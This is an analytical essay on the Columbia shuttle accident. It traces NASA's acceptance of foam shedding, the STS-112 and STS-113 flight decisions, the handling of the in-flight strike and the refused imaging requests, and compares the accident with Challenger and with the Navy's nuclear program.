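The next mission, STS-45, came back with two gouges in a reinforced carbon-carbon panel on the front edge of the right wing. The larger measured 1.9 by 1.6 inches. Managers closed the anomaly as unexplained but "most likely orbital debris", although the safety office was still raising concerns two days before the following launch. Laboratory tests later found steel, aluminum and titanium in the panel, but nobody identified the source. Foam probably did not cause the damage. Still, the gouges showed that debris could hit the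 wing's front edge, but NASA never tested what a piece of bipod foam would do to it.

In June 1992, foam that came off during STS-50 caused the largest area of tile damage in the shuttle's history, a gouge 9 inches long, 4.5 inches wide and half an inch deep. The Integration Office in Houston, which was supposed to consider how the shuttle's parts affected each other, called the damage an "accepted flight risk". The tank project at Marshall said that foam loss was "not considered a flight or safety issue". Only the Integration Office acknowledged a threat, but NASA left both assessments on file for ten years.

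NASA also had an estimate of the danger from Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fishback, who calculated in 1990 that tile failures would destroy an orbiter on about one flight in 1,000. Debris accounted for about 40 percent of that risk. About 85 percent of the risk came from 15 percent of the tile area, so the danger depended heavily on where debris hit. NASA wrote to them two years later to praise their work, but the board thought the agency never made full use of it. The study covered only tiles, so it did not estimate the danger to the panels on the wing's front edge.

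By 1993 managers were closing foam anomalies by noting that the loss was "in-family". But NASA classed the damage from STS-87, launched in November 1997, as out-of-family, and acted on it. Columbia had come back from that flight with 308 marks, 109 of them longer than an inch. Popcorn-sized pieces of foam had started coming off earlier in the climb than usual. Engineers traced this to a new gas that NASA had adopted for making most of the foam, to cut its use of chlorofluorocarbons. Workers still made the bipod ramps with the old gas. The engineers thinned the foam, made vent holes in it and checked the results over nine flights.

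After the tenth flight, managers decided that the shedding had fallen to an "acceptable level" and closed the anomaly. According to the board, the repairs had only returned the shedding to the level of earlier flights. NASA had used those flights as its standard, although none of them had met the debris requirement.

### STS-112 and the decision to keep flying

On 7 October 2002, a large piece of the left bipod ramp came off 33 seconds after Atlantis launched on STS-112. It missed the orbiter and hit the ring that attached a booster to the tank, making a hole about 4 inches wide and 3 inches deep in the ring's foam. The specialists who studied the launch film recommended that NASA log the loss as an In-Flight Anomaly, as it had for every earlier bipod loss it knew about.

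The Program Requirements Control Board, a panel of managers headed by shuttle program manager Ron Dittemore, rejected the recommendation and gave the tank project an "action" to find the cause and propose a correction. NASA had to deal with an anomaly before the next launch, but it could set any date for an action. The panel chose 5 December, although it planned to launch the next shuttle, STS-113, on 10 November. Managers later postponed the deadline until after Columbia's flight.

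The choice of label also affected NASA's records. Foam strikes entered the main problem database only if managers had declared them anomalies, so anyone searching the database for a trend would have missed the latest large loss.

At the Flight Readiness Review for STS-113 on 31 October, Jerry Smelser, the tank project manager, presented the case for flying. One slide said that foam loss had "never been a 'Safety of Flight' issue". The table gives more of the wording and the problems with each argument. The Columbia board identified most of these problems. "Closeout" here means the finished foam covering.

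| Wording on the slides | Problem |
|---|---|
| "Current bipod ramp closeout has not been changed since STS-54 (ET-51)" | This was false. NASA had changed the ramp's design as of tank 76. |
| "no design / process / equipment changes over the last 60 ETs" | This was false for the same reason. |
| "performed by experienced practitioners" | Experience did not make another loss less likely. The slide included the workers on tank 115, which had just shed its foam. |
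| The chance of losing foam from the ramp was "no higher/no lower than previous flights" | The left ramp had been losing foam on about one flight in ten. |
| "The Orbiter has not yet experienced 'Safety of Flight' damage from loss of foam" | Past luck and past safety would look the same. |

The slides concluded that the tank was "safe to fly with no new concerns (and no added risk)". The headquarters safety office also estimated a 99 percent chance that foam would not come off the same area again, even though nobody had corrected anything. It counted only the 61 flights since the previous loss it knew about, leaving out the three earlier losses, and treated the two ramps on each tank as equally likely to shed foam, although only the left one ever had. This gave one loss among 122 ramps, or about a 99 percent chance of no loss. The board's later count of one loss in ten flights would have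 given about 90 percent.

NASA's head of safety examined the argument at the review. The participants then agreed to call foam shedding an "accepted risk" instead of "not a safety-of-flight" issue. The new label amounted to admitting that foam could threaten the orbiter, but they signed the certificate for STS-113, and NASA did not change the tank. The shuttle took off at night, so no pictures show whether the ramp lost foam again.

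The review for Columbia's flight did not discuss the bipod loss. The program's rules required discussion only of anomalies, and the loss was still classified as an action. Linda Ham, who led the Mission Management Team during that flight, had attended both the panel's meeting and the October review. In January 2003 she wrote that the rationale for flying "was lousy then and still is", but neither she nor Dittemore had questioned it at the October review.

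Stopping to fix the ramp would have delayed flights that NASA was under pressure to launch on time. STS-113 was due to bring home a space station crew before they passed a limit of 180 days in orbit. NASA also had to convince the White House and Congress that it could keep to a schedule. It had promised to launch a section of the station called Node 2 on 19 February 2004, and headquarters sent managers a screen saver that counted down to the date. In late summer 2002, NASA needed to fly ten missions in less than 16 months to meet that date.

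The Columbia board concluded that the schedule "may well have subtly influenced" how managers handled the foam. This remains an inference, because there is no record of anyone refusing to log the anomaly because of the schedule. The timing supports the inference, since NASA departed from its usual practice just when following that practice could have delayed an important launch.

### Faults that did ground the fleet

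Schedule pressure is not the whole explanation, because Dittemore had stopped all shuttle flights a few months earlier over cracks less than a third of an inch long. Spaceflight Now's *A trying summer for NASA* reports that inspectors found the first crack on Atlantis on 17 June 2002, in a metal liner inside a pipe that carried liquid hydrogen to a main engine. They soon found similar cracks in the other three orbiters. In the Los Angeles Times' *Cracks in Fuel Lines Ground All Shuttles*, Dittemore said, "We're not going to fly until we're satisfied that we understand this problem."

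NASA was not sure that the cracks were dangerous, and Dittemore said that further analysis might show that no repairs were necessary. But a NASA spokesman told CBS News, "When there is something that we don't understand, it is a safety concern". Keith Cowing, a frequent critic of the agency, told CBS that safety had never counted for more in NASA's culture. The shuttles did not fly again until October.

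NASA did not understand why foam came off the bipod ramp either, so by the spokesman's rule it should have stopped flying for that too. The cracks had a similar record of safe flights. Dittemore thought the shuttles might have been flying with them since the program began 21 years earlier. So a long run of safe landings was not enough by itself to make NASA accept a fault.

One difference was that engineers could easily picture how a cracked liner might cause a disaster, because a chip of metal could break off and enter a turbine spinning at thousands of revolutions per minute. Foam seemed harmless by comparison. According to Florida Today's *Fixing the Foam*, even engineers who had worked on the foam for decades never feared a catastrophe like the one that destroyed Columbia. They mostly saw popcorn-sized pieces of a material so light that it is hard to imagine it damaging a spacecraft.

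The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA stopped flights for faults with a clear link to losing a mission, such as bad wiring or cracked metal balls in the struts of the fuel lines, but treated foam as a nagging problem of little consequence. Vaughan likewise distinguishes plain dangers from ambiguous ones. This distinction probably explains much of why NASA treated foam differently, but not why it did not test whether foam was as harmless as it seemed.

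How NASA learned of each fault may also have mattered. Inspectors found the liner cracks all at once, so NASA had no earlier decisions to defend, although the cracks may have been old. A manager who wanted to stop flights over foam would have had to explain why NASA had been wrong to fly after the previous losses. Responsibility for foam was also divided between the tank project, which dealt with the foam, and the orbiter project, which repaired the tiles. The office that should have connected the two did not do so consistently.

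Before Challenger, some engineers wrote increasingly alarmed memos about the O-rings. The Columbia board found nothing similar about foam. The 1989 investigators came closest to recognizing the general danger, but their most urgent case involved booster insulation, which NASA could replace.

NASA's caution about other faults may have made it harder to halt flights over foam. The delays over the liners and struts used up the spare time in the schedule, and the remaining time and money went to problems managers had already classed as serious.

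### What safe landings can prove

The slides for STS-113 relied heavily on the fact that foam had not caused serious damage in "112 flights". By the board's count, there had been only 111 shuttle flights by then, including Challenger's last.

Suppose that every event of a certain kind has the same probability p of causing a disaster, and that the outcome of one does not affect another. The chance that n such events all end safely is (1 − p)^n. If p were large, a long safe run would be unlikely. Statisticians often rule out any value of p that would have given the observed run less than a 5 percent chance. The highest remaining value is called the 95 percent upper bound. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives

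p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The left bipod ramp had lost foam at least six times before Columbia's last flight, and the orbiter landed safely each time. At 95 percent confidence, six safe landings could not rule out a risk as high as about 39 percent that the next such loss would destroy the orbiter, though the real risk may have been much lower.

| Events that ended safely | Upper bound on the risk per event |
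|---|---|
| 3 bipod losses, the number on the slides | 63% |
| 6 bipod losses, the number confirmed later | 39% |
| 10 bipod losses, allowing for flights without clear pictures | 26% |
| 111 flights of any kind | 2.7% |

The 111 flights are the 113 that the board counted, minus the last flights of Columbia and Challenger. Challenger's ended before re-entry could test the tiles. The upper bound of 2.7 percent still amounts to one loss in 37 flights. At that rate, NASA would have about a 93 percent chance of losing an orbiter within 100 flights. The bound also describes the average risk across all 111 flights, most of which had no known bipod foam loss. After STS-112, managers needed to know the risk when a large piece of the ramp came off, and they had only a handful of cases to judge from.

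Six safe outcomes can also easily occur when the risk is high. If one bipod foam loss in seven were fatal, six in a row would still end safely about 40 percent of the time ((6/7)^6 ≈ 0.40).

The calculation assumes that the events are independent and similar, but the bipod losses were not very similar. The missing pieces ranged from 1 by 3 inches to about 26 by 10. The smallest loss is weak evidence of the damage the largest could do, and leaving it out raises the upper bound from 39 to 45 percent. The foam from STS-112 did not hit the orbiter, so it provided no evidence that the tiles or wing panels could survive such a strike. Tanks also changed over the years, and foam could come off at different speeds and angles. But if the ramp shed foam at the same rate on the 41 flights without clear pictures, about four more safe cases would lower the bound to 26 percent, which is still far too high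 for a crewed spacecraft.

Counting landings also leaves out how close each flight came to disaster. STS-27R is one of the 111 safe flights, but Atlantis may have survived only because the missing tile happened to cover a thick metal plate. This near miss should have raised NASA's estimate of the danger from debris. Managers could have learned much more from impact tests and a better understanding of the foam than from another safe landing, but NASA never fired a piece of bipod foam at a wing panel before the Columbia accident.

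## Columbia's last flight and the board's comparison with Challenger

Columbia launched on 16 January 2003 with a crew of seven on STS-107, a 16-day science mission. About 81.7 seconds after liftoff, a large piece of the left bipod ramp came off the tank and hit the left wing. NASA's photo specialists found the strike on film the next morning but couldn't see what damage it had done. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, NASA had five camera sites for following a shuttle until it passed out of view. Two did not capture the strike, one lost track of Columbia, one had a badly maintained lens that was out of focus, and one showed only the top of the wing.

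The specialists had never seen such a large piece of foam hit an orbiter so late in the climb. Their chair, Bob Page, asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager at Kennedy Space Center, to get pictures of the wing in orbit. The military could take such pictures.

Senior managers were already much less worried. That Friday afternoon, before anyone had analyzed the strike, a log entry recorded that the contractors would not work on it over the holiday weekend. One reason listed was "the toughness of the RCC", the reinforced carbon-carbon panels on the front edge of the wing. Boeing's engineers worked through the weekend anyway.

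United Space Alliance, the main contractor, classed the strike as out-of-family. NASA's procedures then required a "Tiger Team" with set duties under the program's managers. Instead, the engineers formed a looser group called the Debris Assessment Team, led by Rodney Rocha, NASA's chief engineer for heat protection, and Pam Madera of United Space Alliance. Managers gave the team a deadline of 24 January but no other guidance. By Monday, a log entry included a comparison of the foam with the piece lost on STS-112. The board read this as an early attempt to treat the strike as nearly in-family.

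### The Crater analysis

Boeing's engineers estimated that the foam measured either 20 by 20 by 2 inches or 20 by 16 by 6 inches. They thought it had hit the wing at about 510 miles per hour and at an angle of less than 20 degrees. The board later found these estimates "remarkably accurate". To predict the damage, the engineers used a formula called Crater, which NASA normally used on launch day to judge whether small pieces of ice might harm the tiles. It gives the depth p to which debris will dig into a tile:

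p = 0.0195 × (L/d)^0.45 × d × ρ^0.27 × (V − V*)^(2/3) / (S^(1/4) × T^(1/6))

L, d and ρ are the length, diameter and density of the debris. V is the part of its speed at right angles to the surface, and V* is the speed needed to break the tile's coating. S and T are the tile's strength and density. The constant 0.0195 comes from experiments.

Crater's predicted depth grows in proportion to the debris's diameter if its shape and speed stay the same. Engineers had validated Crater for diameters of 0.4 to 2 inches, but they entered about 6 inches for Columbia's foam. No test piece had been larger than 3 cubic inches. The board put the foam at about 1,200 cubic inches, 400 times that volume. The team thought at the time that it might be 640 times that volume.

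The Boeing engineer who did the analysis had used Crater only twice before and had doubts about using it for this strike. He did not consult the company's more experienced analysts in California. Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tiles were thick, which would have exposed the aluminum underneath to the heat of re-entry.

The team gave two reasons to expect milder damage than Crater predicted. In tests, Crater had predicted deeper holes than the debris made, and it did not allow for the stronger layer at the bottom of each tile. But the tests had used small pieces fired at single tiles, so they could not show whether Crater would also overestimate the damage from a piece hundreds of times larger.

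The analysis of the carbon panels was weaker still. Engineers had a similar formula, based on 1984 tests with pieces of ice less than an inch across. It predicted that debris would break through a panel at angles above 15 degrees, and on one of the possible paths the team considered, the foam would hit at 21 degrees. The team judged that the foam would not break through because it is less dense than ice. Some members were uncomfortable with this reasoning, but the team did no further analysis of the panels.

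### Three requests for pictures

The engineers agreed they needed to see the wing. Columbia had no robot arm on this flight, and the crew could not see the nearest carbon panels from the windows. On Sunday 19 January Rocha asked a manager whether the crew would inspect the wing, but got no answer. NASA staff made three separate requests for outside pictures.

| Date | Who asked whom | How it ended |
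|---|---|---|
| 17 January | Bob Page asked Wayne Hale | Hale contacted the military on 22 January, and Linda Ham stopped the effort the same morning |
| 21 January | Bob White of United Space Alliance asked Lambert Austin, head of shuttle integration in Houston | Austin asked the military what it would take, and Ham's decision ended this request too |
| 21 January | Rocha asked Paul Shack, a manager in the engineering department | Shack passed on word that the orbiter's managers were not asking for outside help |

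Rocha asked in an e-mail, "Can we petition (beg) for outside agency assistance?" He warned that without pictures the team's answers might range from acceptable to "horrible". Because he sent the request through his own department instead of the Mission Management Team, it looked less urgent to the shuttle's managers.

On the morning of 22 January, military staff started looking for suitable cameras, but NASA canceled the request within 90 minutes of making it. Ham, who led the Mission Management Team, had asked several managers whether they had a "requirement" for pictures, and none said yes. She did not ask the Debris Assessment Team. According to notes from that day, she said that "even if we saw something, we couldn't do anything about it". She also worried that turning Columbia toward a camera would interrupt the science experiments. Other managers expected the pictures to be poor, but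 nobody in the mission's chain of command had the security clearance to know how good they could be.

The team took the cancellation as a refusal of its own request, though it was partly a response to Hale's. A manager had told Madera that NASA would seek pictures only for a "mandatory need". When the board later asked team members what that meant, most shrugged. To justify the request, they had to show that the damage was probably dangerous, which they could not do without pictures.

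This reversed NASA's usual burden of proof, under which engineers have to show that a flight is safe. The same thing had happened the night before Challenger's launch, when Thiokol's engineers found that they had to prove the booster would fail. Yet none of the e-mails and transcripts in the board's account of these 16 days mentions Challenger. Rocha wrote an e-mail that called the decision "wrong (and bordering on irresponsible)" and instead invoked NASA's safety posters, which read "If it's not safe, say so". He showed it to a colleague but never sent it because he did not want to go over his managers' heads. The next day he declined a Mission Control official's offer to pursue the pictures for him because he thought the program's managers would refuse.

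### What the managers discussed

The Mission Management Team was supposed to meet every day but met only five times during the flight. It first discussed the strike on 21 January, after dealing with a leaking water separator and a jammed camera. Ham said the damage was "not really a factor during the flight", because little could be done about it. She was more interested in whether NASA had been justified in flying after the earlier foam losses.

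That question mattered for the next flight, STS-114, which Ham was also due to help manage. If the old justification failed, NASA's rules would require it to deal with the foam before launching again. STS-114 was about a month away, and delaying it could hold up Node 2, the space station section due to launch in February 2004. By December 2002 the schedule had no spare time, and managers already expected Node 2 to be a month or two late. NASA also planned to refit Columbia for station flights as soon as it landed.

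The board concluded that the program was concerned about the strike mostly because of the schedule. Senior managers denied undue pressure, but many workers disagreed. One told the board that the pressure acted "subconsciously": "even though you don't want it to affect decision-making, it probably does". Ham's questions fit the board's conclusion, but she could also have asked them because she sincerely believed that Columbia was safe and had moved on to the next problem.

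The managers did not think foam was always harmless. On 22 January Ham asked whether NASA could say foam was too light to endanger an orbiter. Austin answered "NO" and listed the carbon panels among the areas of most concern. Calvin Schomburg, an engineer whom managers trusted on tiles, wrote that a large enough piece could destroy the shuttle if it hit one of 200 to 400 tile locations. But he expected this strike to leave only a gouge like those from two or three earlier strikes. He was not an expert on the carbon panels, and nobody asked for a second opinion.

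Late on 23 January a flight director e-mailed Columbia's commander and pilot about the foam strike so that a reporter's question would not surprise them. He wrote that the strike was otherwise "not even worth mentioning", that experts had no concern about damage to the tiles or panels, and that there was "absolutely no concern for entry". The Debris Assessment Team had not yet presented its results.

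The team presented its analysis at seven the next morning, in a room so full that people stood in the hallway. It reported that the analysis did not show a safety-of-flight issue but stressed how uncertain this was. An hour later Don McCormack, who had heard the briefing, summarized it for the Mission Management Team without the charts. He mentioned "a lot of uncertainty" about the foam's size and where it had hit. Ham asked whether the strike was only a repair issue, and McCormack agreed. Nobody asked a technical question, and the official minutes left out the strike.

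Over the next few days the engineers' objections faded. They finished analyzing a possible strike near the landing gear door, and Rocha accepted that it was not a safety-of-flight issue. On 27 January several engineers told their manager that they agreed, although most of those working on it still wanted pictures. At Langley Research Center, Robert Daugherty, a landing gear specialist, arranged after-hours simulations of a landing with two flat tires. His e-mail of 28 January asked whether people were "crossing their fingers and hoping for the best", but he did not take his concerns to the Mission Management Team. The next day a senior official at headquarters agreed to accept pictures from the military if taking them did not interfere with other work. Nobody took any pictures.

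Pictures of the damage might have helped save the crew. After the accident, the board asked NASA whether it could have saved them if it had found the damage early. NASA studied whether it could have rushed Atlantis into orbit to collect the astronauts, or had them patch the wing during a spacewalk. The board thought such efforts might have brought the crew home, so it rejected the managers' belief that nothing could have been done.

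### The breakup and the foam test

On the morning of 1 February, Columbia re-entered the atmosphere with a hole in the front edge of its left wing. Hot gas flowed in and weakened the aluminum structure from inside. Mission Control lost readings from sensors in the wing, then from those on the left tires. The orbiter broke apart over Texas.

A few days later, Ron Dittemore, the shuttle program manager, held up a piece of foam at a press conference and discounted it as a probable cause. "We were comfortable with it," he said. Vaughan thinks a manager might have said the same about O-ring erosion before 1986.

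Investigators then ran a kind of test that NASA had never run. In July 2003, at the Southwest Research Institute in San Antonio, they used a gas gun to fire a 1.67-pound block of foam at a carbon panel from an orbiter's wing. The block hit at about 530 miles per hour and made a hole roughly 16 inches across.

Foam could do this because of its speed relative to the wing. The air abruptly slowed the light piece, and the wing ran into it. A 1.67-pound piece moving at 750 feet per second, Boeing's estimate, has about 14,600 foot-pounds of energy. The specifications required tiles and panels to withstand only 0.006 foot-pounds. At an angle of 20 degrees, most of the motion would be along the surface, but the motion at right angles to it would still carry about 1,700 foot-pounds. Anyone with Boeing's estimates could have done this calculation during the flight. It would have shown that the foam's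 lightness was a poor reason for confidence, though it would not have proved that the panel had broken.

### What the two accidents had in common

Chapter 8 of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's report compares the two accidents in detail, covering how NASA came to accept each fault, how budgets and politics shaped the agency, and how people made the last decisions before each loss. The table lists the board's main parallels.

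| | Challenger | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Fault the design did not allow | Hot gas damaging the O-rings | Foam striking the orbiter |
| Late warning | Soot between the two O-rings after the cold launch of January 1985 | A large piece lost from the bipod ramp in October 2002 |
| Data NASA lacked | How cold affected O-ring erosion | What bipod foam would do to a wing panel |
| Burden of proof | Thiokol's engineers had to show that the cold was unsafe | The Debris Assessment Team had to show that the strike was unsafe |
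| Final call for comments | Engineers who still objected kept quiet | Engineers who still wanted pictures kept quiet |
| Contractor's analysis | NASA accepted Thiokol's reversal | NASA accepted Boeing's use of Crater |
| Safety staff | Nobody invited them | They attended and agreed |
| What NASA told the crew | The cold was not a problem | The foam was not a problem |

The parallels are strongest in the years before each accident, when NASA gradually accepted each fault, flight by flight. Some other parallels are less significant, since junior staff in many organizations hesitate to contradict their managers. Vaughan worked on the board's chapter, so its close match with her theory is not an independent test of that theory.

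### How the accidents differed

Vaughan points out that NASA had planned for tile damage from the design stage, whereas O-ring erosion came as a surprise. Foam strikes therefore fit her definition of the normalization of deviance less well than the erosion does. They were a fault under NASA's written requirements, but its staff may never have treated them as one for long.

She suggests that no trail of worried memos preceded Columbia, perhaps also because NASA began treating foam damage as routine so early. If so, the pattern was harder to recognize the second time, because a manager in 2002 would have had to notice the trend without a warning like the Boisjoly memo that a manager could have read in 1985.

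The final discussions also differed. Challenger's was a two-and-a-half-hour teleconference among 34 people before launch. Columbia's took place after launch and lasted two weeks, among engineers at several centers who e-mailed one another freely. Columbia's engineers had far more time to find out what had happened, and at first they were asking only for pictures. So a lack of time does not explain the Columbia failure, although it may have contributed to Challenger's.

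Vaughan also notes that one organizational cause the board listed for Columbia, an "informal chain of command" that operated outside NASA's rules, did not apply to Challenger. By her account, managers followed the rules before Challenger. During Columbia's flight, managers skipped required meetings and relied on private talks with Schomburg, while criticizing engineers for not using "official channels". Her theory explains how people can accept danger while following the rules, so it doesn't fully account for managers who followed them selectively.

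### Hindsight

People usually apply the label "normalization of deviance" after something has gone wrong, when the warnings are easy to pick out. Vaughan accepts that this is a problem and cites the management scholar William Starbuck on how a bad outcome draws attention to everything negative that came before it.

The danger was not obvious. When Daugherty wrote the e-mails that read like a prophecy, he was thinking about a dangerous landing, not a breakup in the air. The board's chapter on the two accidents cites a March 2003 *New York Times* report in which he said that he had been hypothesizing, not predicting disaster. The engineers who briefed their manager on 27 January also said that they saw no safety-of-flight issue.

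The best reply to the charge of hindsight is that much of the evidence dates from before the accident, when nobody knew how the flight would end. NASA's ban on debris was decades old. In 2000 an outside team warned NASA against using past success to justify more risk. In October 2002 the film specialists asked for an anomaly to be logged. After Columbia's launch, three groups requested pictures within six days.

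This reply supports using the label to describe what happened, but not to predict the next accident. NASA had thousands of waivers for critical parts, so someone looking for accepted faults in 2002 would have found many. The theory would have given them no way to tell that foam was the one to fix first.

### Whether the concept fits too much

We would learn little about this accident from a theory that could explain any accident. The sociologist Barry Turner studied 85 accidents and disasters and found that each had a long buildup during which people missed or misread the warnings. Vaughan applies normalization of deviance well beyond engineering, to drug use in professional sports, the abuse of prisoners by the US military in Iraq, and the fraud at Enron. Researchers also use other theories to explain the same events. The master's thesis *Analysis of NASA's Post-Challenger Response and Relationship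 to the Columbia Accident* (Gregory, Marcellino and Moyer, 2006) applies both normalization of deviance and groupthink, the tendency of close-knit groups to suppress doubts, to the shuttle accidents.

Vaughan's account, however, applies only when an organization repeatedly violates a standard it set for itself and officially accepts each violation. It would not cover an accident caused by a fault nobody had seen, or one in which managers knew that death was likely and flew anyway. It also does not fit NASA's response to the cracked fuel liners in 2002, because NASA grounded the shuttles at once. The records on foam and O-rings could have contradicted the theory, but they largely supported it.

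A bigger weakness is that researchers have mostly studied organizations that suffered disasters. Vaughan says less is known about organizations that began accepting small faults and then recovered. Without those cases, nobody can say how often accepting small faults leads to catastrophe, or why it does in some organizations and not in others.

### Individual responsibility

Some critics think the concept excuses managers too easily. In the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow objected that Vaughan's account of Challenger explained the launch decision by culture instead of power. In his view, managers overruled the engineers because they had the power to do so. The same could be said of Ham, who ended the effort to get pictures with a few phone calls.

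The Columbia Accident Investigation Board argued that investigations often go wrong by finding the broken part and then the person closest to it. Replacing that person can create the false belief that the problem is solved. NASA moved the managers involved in the Challenger decision, yet had a similar accident 17 years later. Blaming individuals can also miss the people with power. After Vaughan spoke at NASA headquarters, two administrators asked her why the agency shouldn't simply replace the engineers who had protested before each accident and then backed down.

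The board faulted the managers, writing that their claims not to have heard the engineers' concerns "were due in part to their not asking or listening". Years of official reviews help explain why Ham thought foam was a repair issue, and many people in her position would probably have thought the same. But the reviews do not explain why she asked several managers about the pictures and never asked the engineers who were analyzing the strike.

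## Who was taught the lesson before 2003: NASA and the nuclear Navy

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board "had a hard time understanding" how, after Challenger, NASA could have missed the trend in foam losses. The Rogers Commission and Vaughan had both described a similar trend, but there is little sign that NASA taught its staff to look for such trends. The Navy's nuclear propulsion program taught its staff to look for them, using Challenger as its example.

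### Who called Vaughan after 1996

On 23 April 2003 Vaughan testified at one of the board's public hearings in Houston. John Logsdon, a board member, asked whether she had had any dealings with NASA since her book came out. According to the transcript in the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume VI* (2003), she said no, and NASA had never invited her to speak to a training program either. "NASA never called," she said. Many others had been in touch, including people in nuclear regulation and ordinary businesses. She had also spoken to the US Forest Service's wildfire crews and attended a physicians' conference on errors in hospitals.

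Even so, some people at NASA may have known the book. Some veterans of the booster project knew Vaughan's argument before publication because she had sent the manuscript to the people she interviewed. After Columbia, many people e-mailed her to say that they had already read the book and saw the likeness. In *NASA Revisited*, an account of her year with the investigation, Vaughan (2006) lists current and former NASA engineers and safety staff among her correspondents, but she does not say which of them had read the book. NASA's booster manager from the time of Challenger, who had long been out of touch with her, sent a message headed "Déjà Vu All Over Again!"

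A few people at NASA may well have known the concept, but none of this evidence connects it with the managers who dealt with the foam, and NASA does not seem to have taught it. In a progress report on an exchange with the Navy, NASA (2003) acknowledged that it had no regular training requirement in system safety and safety-critical decisions for all its project managers and their teams. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA had not used any of its past accidents to train new engineers or future managers. The agency kept a database of lessons learned, but the board described its use as strictly voluntary.

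Columbia is therefore a poor test of whether people who know about the normalization of deviance can avoid it. People at NASA remembered Challenger, but most of those who dealt with the foam strikes had probably never studied how the O-ring decisions built up.

People who had studied those decisions quickly saw the resemblance. Soon after the accident, Robert Hotz, a former member of the Rogers Commission, said of NASA in the Los Angeles Times' *Scrutiny on NASA Decision Process*, "They knew they had a problem, but they lived with it." Hotz was speaking with hindsight, however.

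### NASA's change of mind

NASA's leaders did not welcome Vaughan's testimony. Sean O'Keefe, the Administrator, remarked, "Book sales must be up." An associate administrator then telephoned her and talked for about two hours. He denied that the two accidents had anything in common and described all the changes NASA had made after Challenger. Vaughan wondered whether he was sincere or giving her the official line. He may well have been sincere, since he had overseen those changes and had good reason to think they had fixed the problem.

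Meanwhile, copies of Vaughan's book were appearing on desks at headquarters and at the Johnson, Kennedy and Marshall centers. The board published its report on 26 August 2003. At a press conference the next morning, the first question to O'Keefe was whether he had read Vaughan's book. "Yes, we're all reading it," he said. The associate administrator admitted to an Associated Press reporter who called him that he had been wrong. NASA invited Vaughan to dinner with its top officials, and the book became required reading at weekend retreats and workshops.

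Vaughan suspected that NASA had invited her because of the press, but she found the officials grieving and unsure how to change the agency's culture. She suggested that NASA fund sociologists and anthropologists to work throughout the agency and report regularly on its culture, and that it replace them every year so they would not come to share its assumptions.

In October she spoke at a retreat for 40 of NASA's leaders. The administrator in charge told them that not everything in the board's report was true. He added that headquarters was checking what it would mean to "legally comply" with the recommendations instead of fully complying. The next day he stayed away while leaders of the shuttle and space station programs met to discuss change. They called headquarters the main obstacle to safety and said they struggled to get their own concerns past the people above them. These senior managers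 had just heard a detailed explanation of both accidents and could describe the problem well, but they did not think they had the power to fix it.

The manager of the space station program wanted to try Vaughan's idea of resident researchers. He dropped it in February 2004 because he feared trouble within the agency if their findings conflicted with a contractor's larger study of NASA's culture.

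### Vaughan's part in the investigation

Harold Gehman, the retired admiral who led the board, read Vaughan's book two weeks after the accident and recommended it to his colleagues. By the time she arrived in Houston to testify, the members investigating the foam decisions already regarded them as another case of the normalization of deviance. They asked her to comment on drafts. In the summer she joined the paid staff and wrote the chapter comparing the accidents.

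The board had planned to rank the organizational causes by importance, but she also persuaded it to treat them as equal and connected. Gehman resisted at first, telling her, "History is a scene setter, not a cause." She wrote a draft to show how NASA's past budgets and decisions had shaped its later ones, and he accepted it. Thirteen readers then spent four hours going through it line by line.

An investigation that began with Vaughan's book was likely to find what the book described. She observes that no competing theory about NASA's part in the accident entered public discussion. But the investigators did look for evidence against her theory. When she first met them, they were already studying other faults from the same period that NASA had stopped flights to fix. Vaughan also changed her mind about schedule pressure. In April she testified that she had seen no sign that it directly affected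 the decisions about Columbia. She accepted that it had only after one of the board's investigators sent in a detailed report that summer.

### The Navy's Challenger seminar

Naval Reactors, a joint organization of the Navy and the Department of Energy, is responsible for every reactor in the Navy's ships, from design to disposal. Hyman Rickover, later an admiral, founded it in 1948 and ran it for 34 years. By 2003 it had 103 reactors and had operated reactors for a combined total of about 5,400 years without a reactor accident.

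In 1996, the year Vaughan's book came out, the Knolls Atomic Power Laboratory began giving the program's staff a three-hour seminar called "The Challenger Accident Re-examined", based partly on the book. An instructor explained how the booster joint failed and reviewed the events that led to the launch, and then the group had a structured discussion of the lessons. According to NASA, the seminar focused on engineering and the need for managers to seek out minority opinions. By May 2003 the laboratory had given it 143 times to more than 5,000 people.

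NASA's description does not use the phrase "normalization of deviance", so the seminar may have taught the story of the O-rings without much of Vaughan's theory. But the staff also learned to take small faults seriously in other ways. In a course for future commanding officers, one instructor discussed radioactivity in megacuries and the next discussed it in picocuries, which are a billion billion times smaller. The second talk showed how small problems become unmanageable if nobody controls them. The program also drew lessons from Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and the Army's SL-1 reactor accident.

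NASA nearly heard all this before Columbia was lost. O'Keefe had started the exchange with the Navy in August 2002, and the first phase dealt with submarine safety. NASA's *NNBE Interim Report* (2002) was ready on 20 December, six weeks before the accident. It noted that the Navy kept authority over technical requirements separate from its program managers, whereas NASA's managers controlled both the programs and their technical requirements. In January 2003 a Navy team visited Kennedy Space Center.

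NASA's team held its first detailed meeting with Naval Reactors on 30 January 2003, while Columbia was in orbit with a hole in its wing. The orbiter broke up two days later, and the exchange paused until mid-April. Fifteen senior NASA managers attended the Challenger seminar on 15 May, by which time the Navy had been teaching its own staff about that accident for seven years.

### How Naval Reactors handles disagreement and small faults

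The seminar was a small part of a system that made it hard to ignore an objection. When a laboratory recommended a change to a reactor, an engineer at headquarters drafted a reply and sent it to everyone whose field it affected. Each of them had to judge whether the action was sound in that field and suitable overall. If they could not agree, the objectors wrote a dissent, and the director heard both sides. The director also received a copy of every draft on pink paper and could put any letter on hold.

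The nuclear Navy's engineers may not take official action by e-mail and must put official telephone calls in writing. During Columbia's flight, Rodney Rocha wrote his strongest objection in an e-mail that he never sent, and Linda Ham ended the effort to get pictures after a few telephone calls.

Managers at Naval Reactors are also responsible for examining a proposal critically when nobody objects to it. Admiral Frank Bowman, the director in 2003, said he was uncomfortable making an important decision if he heard no differing opinions. At NASA, silence usually counted as agreement. The director of Naval Reactors also had an eight-year term, the longest chartered term of any military post, so he was likely to still be there when a compromise began to cause trouble.

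The Navy's nuclear program collects reports of even trivial faults. In 1991, auditors from the General Accounting Office read more than 1,700 of the 12,000 reports from its land-based prototype reactors and found blown fuses, loose wires and mistakes made during training. A crew has to explain how it will prevent each problem from happening again, and other crews receive the report. NASA, by contrast, had not recorded even the large foam loss of October 2002 in its main problem database.

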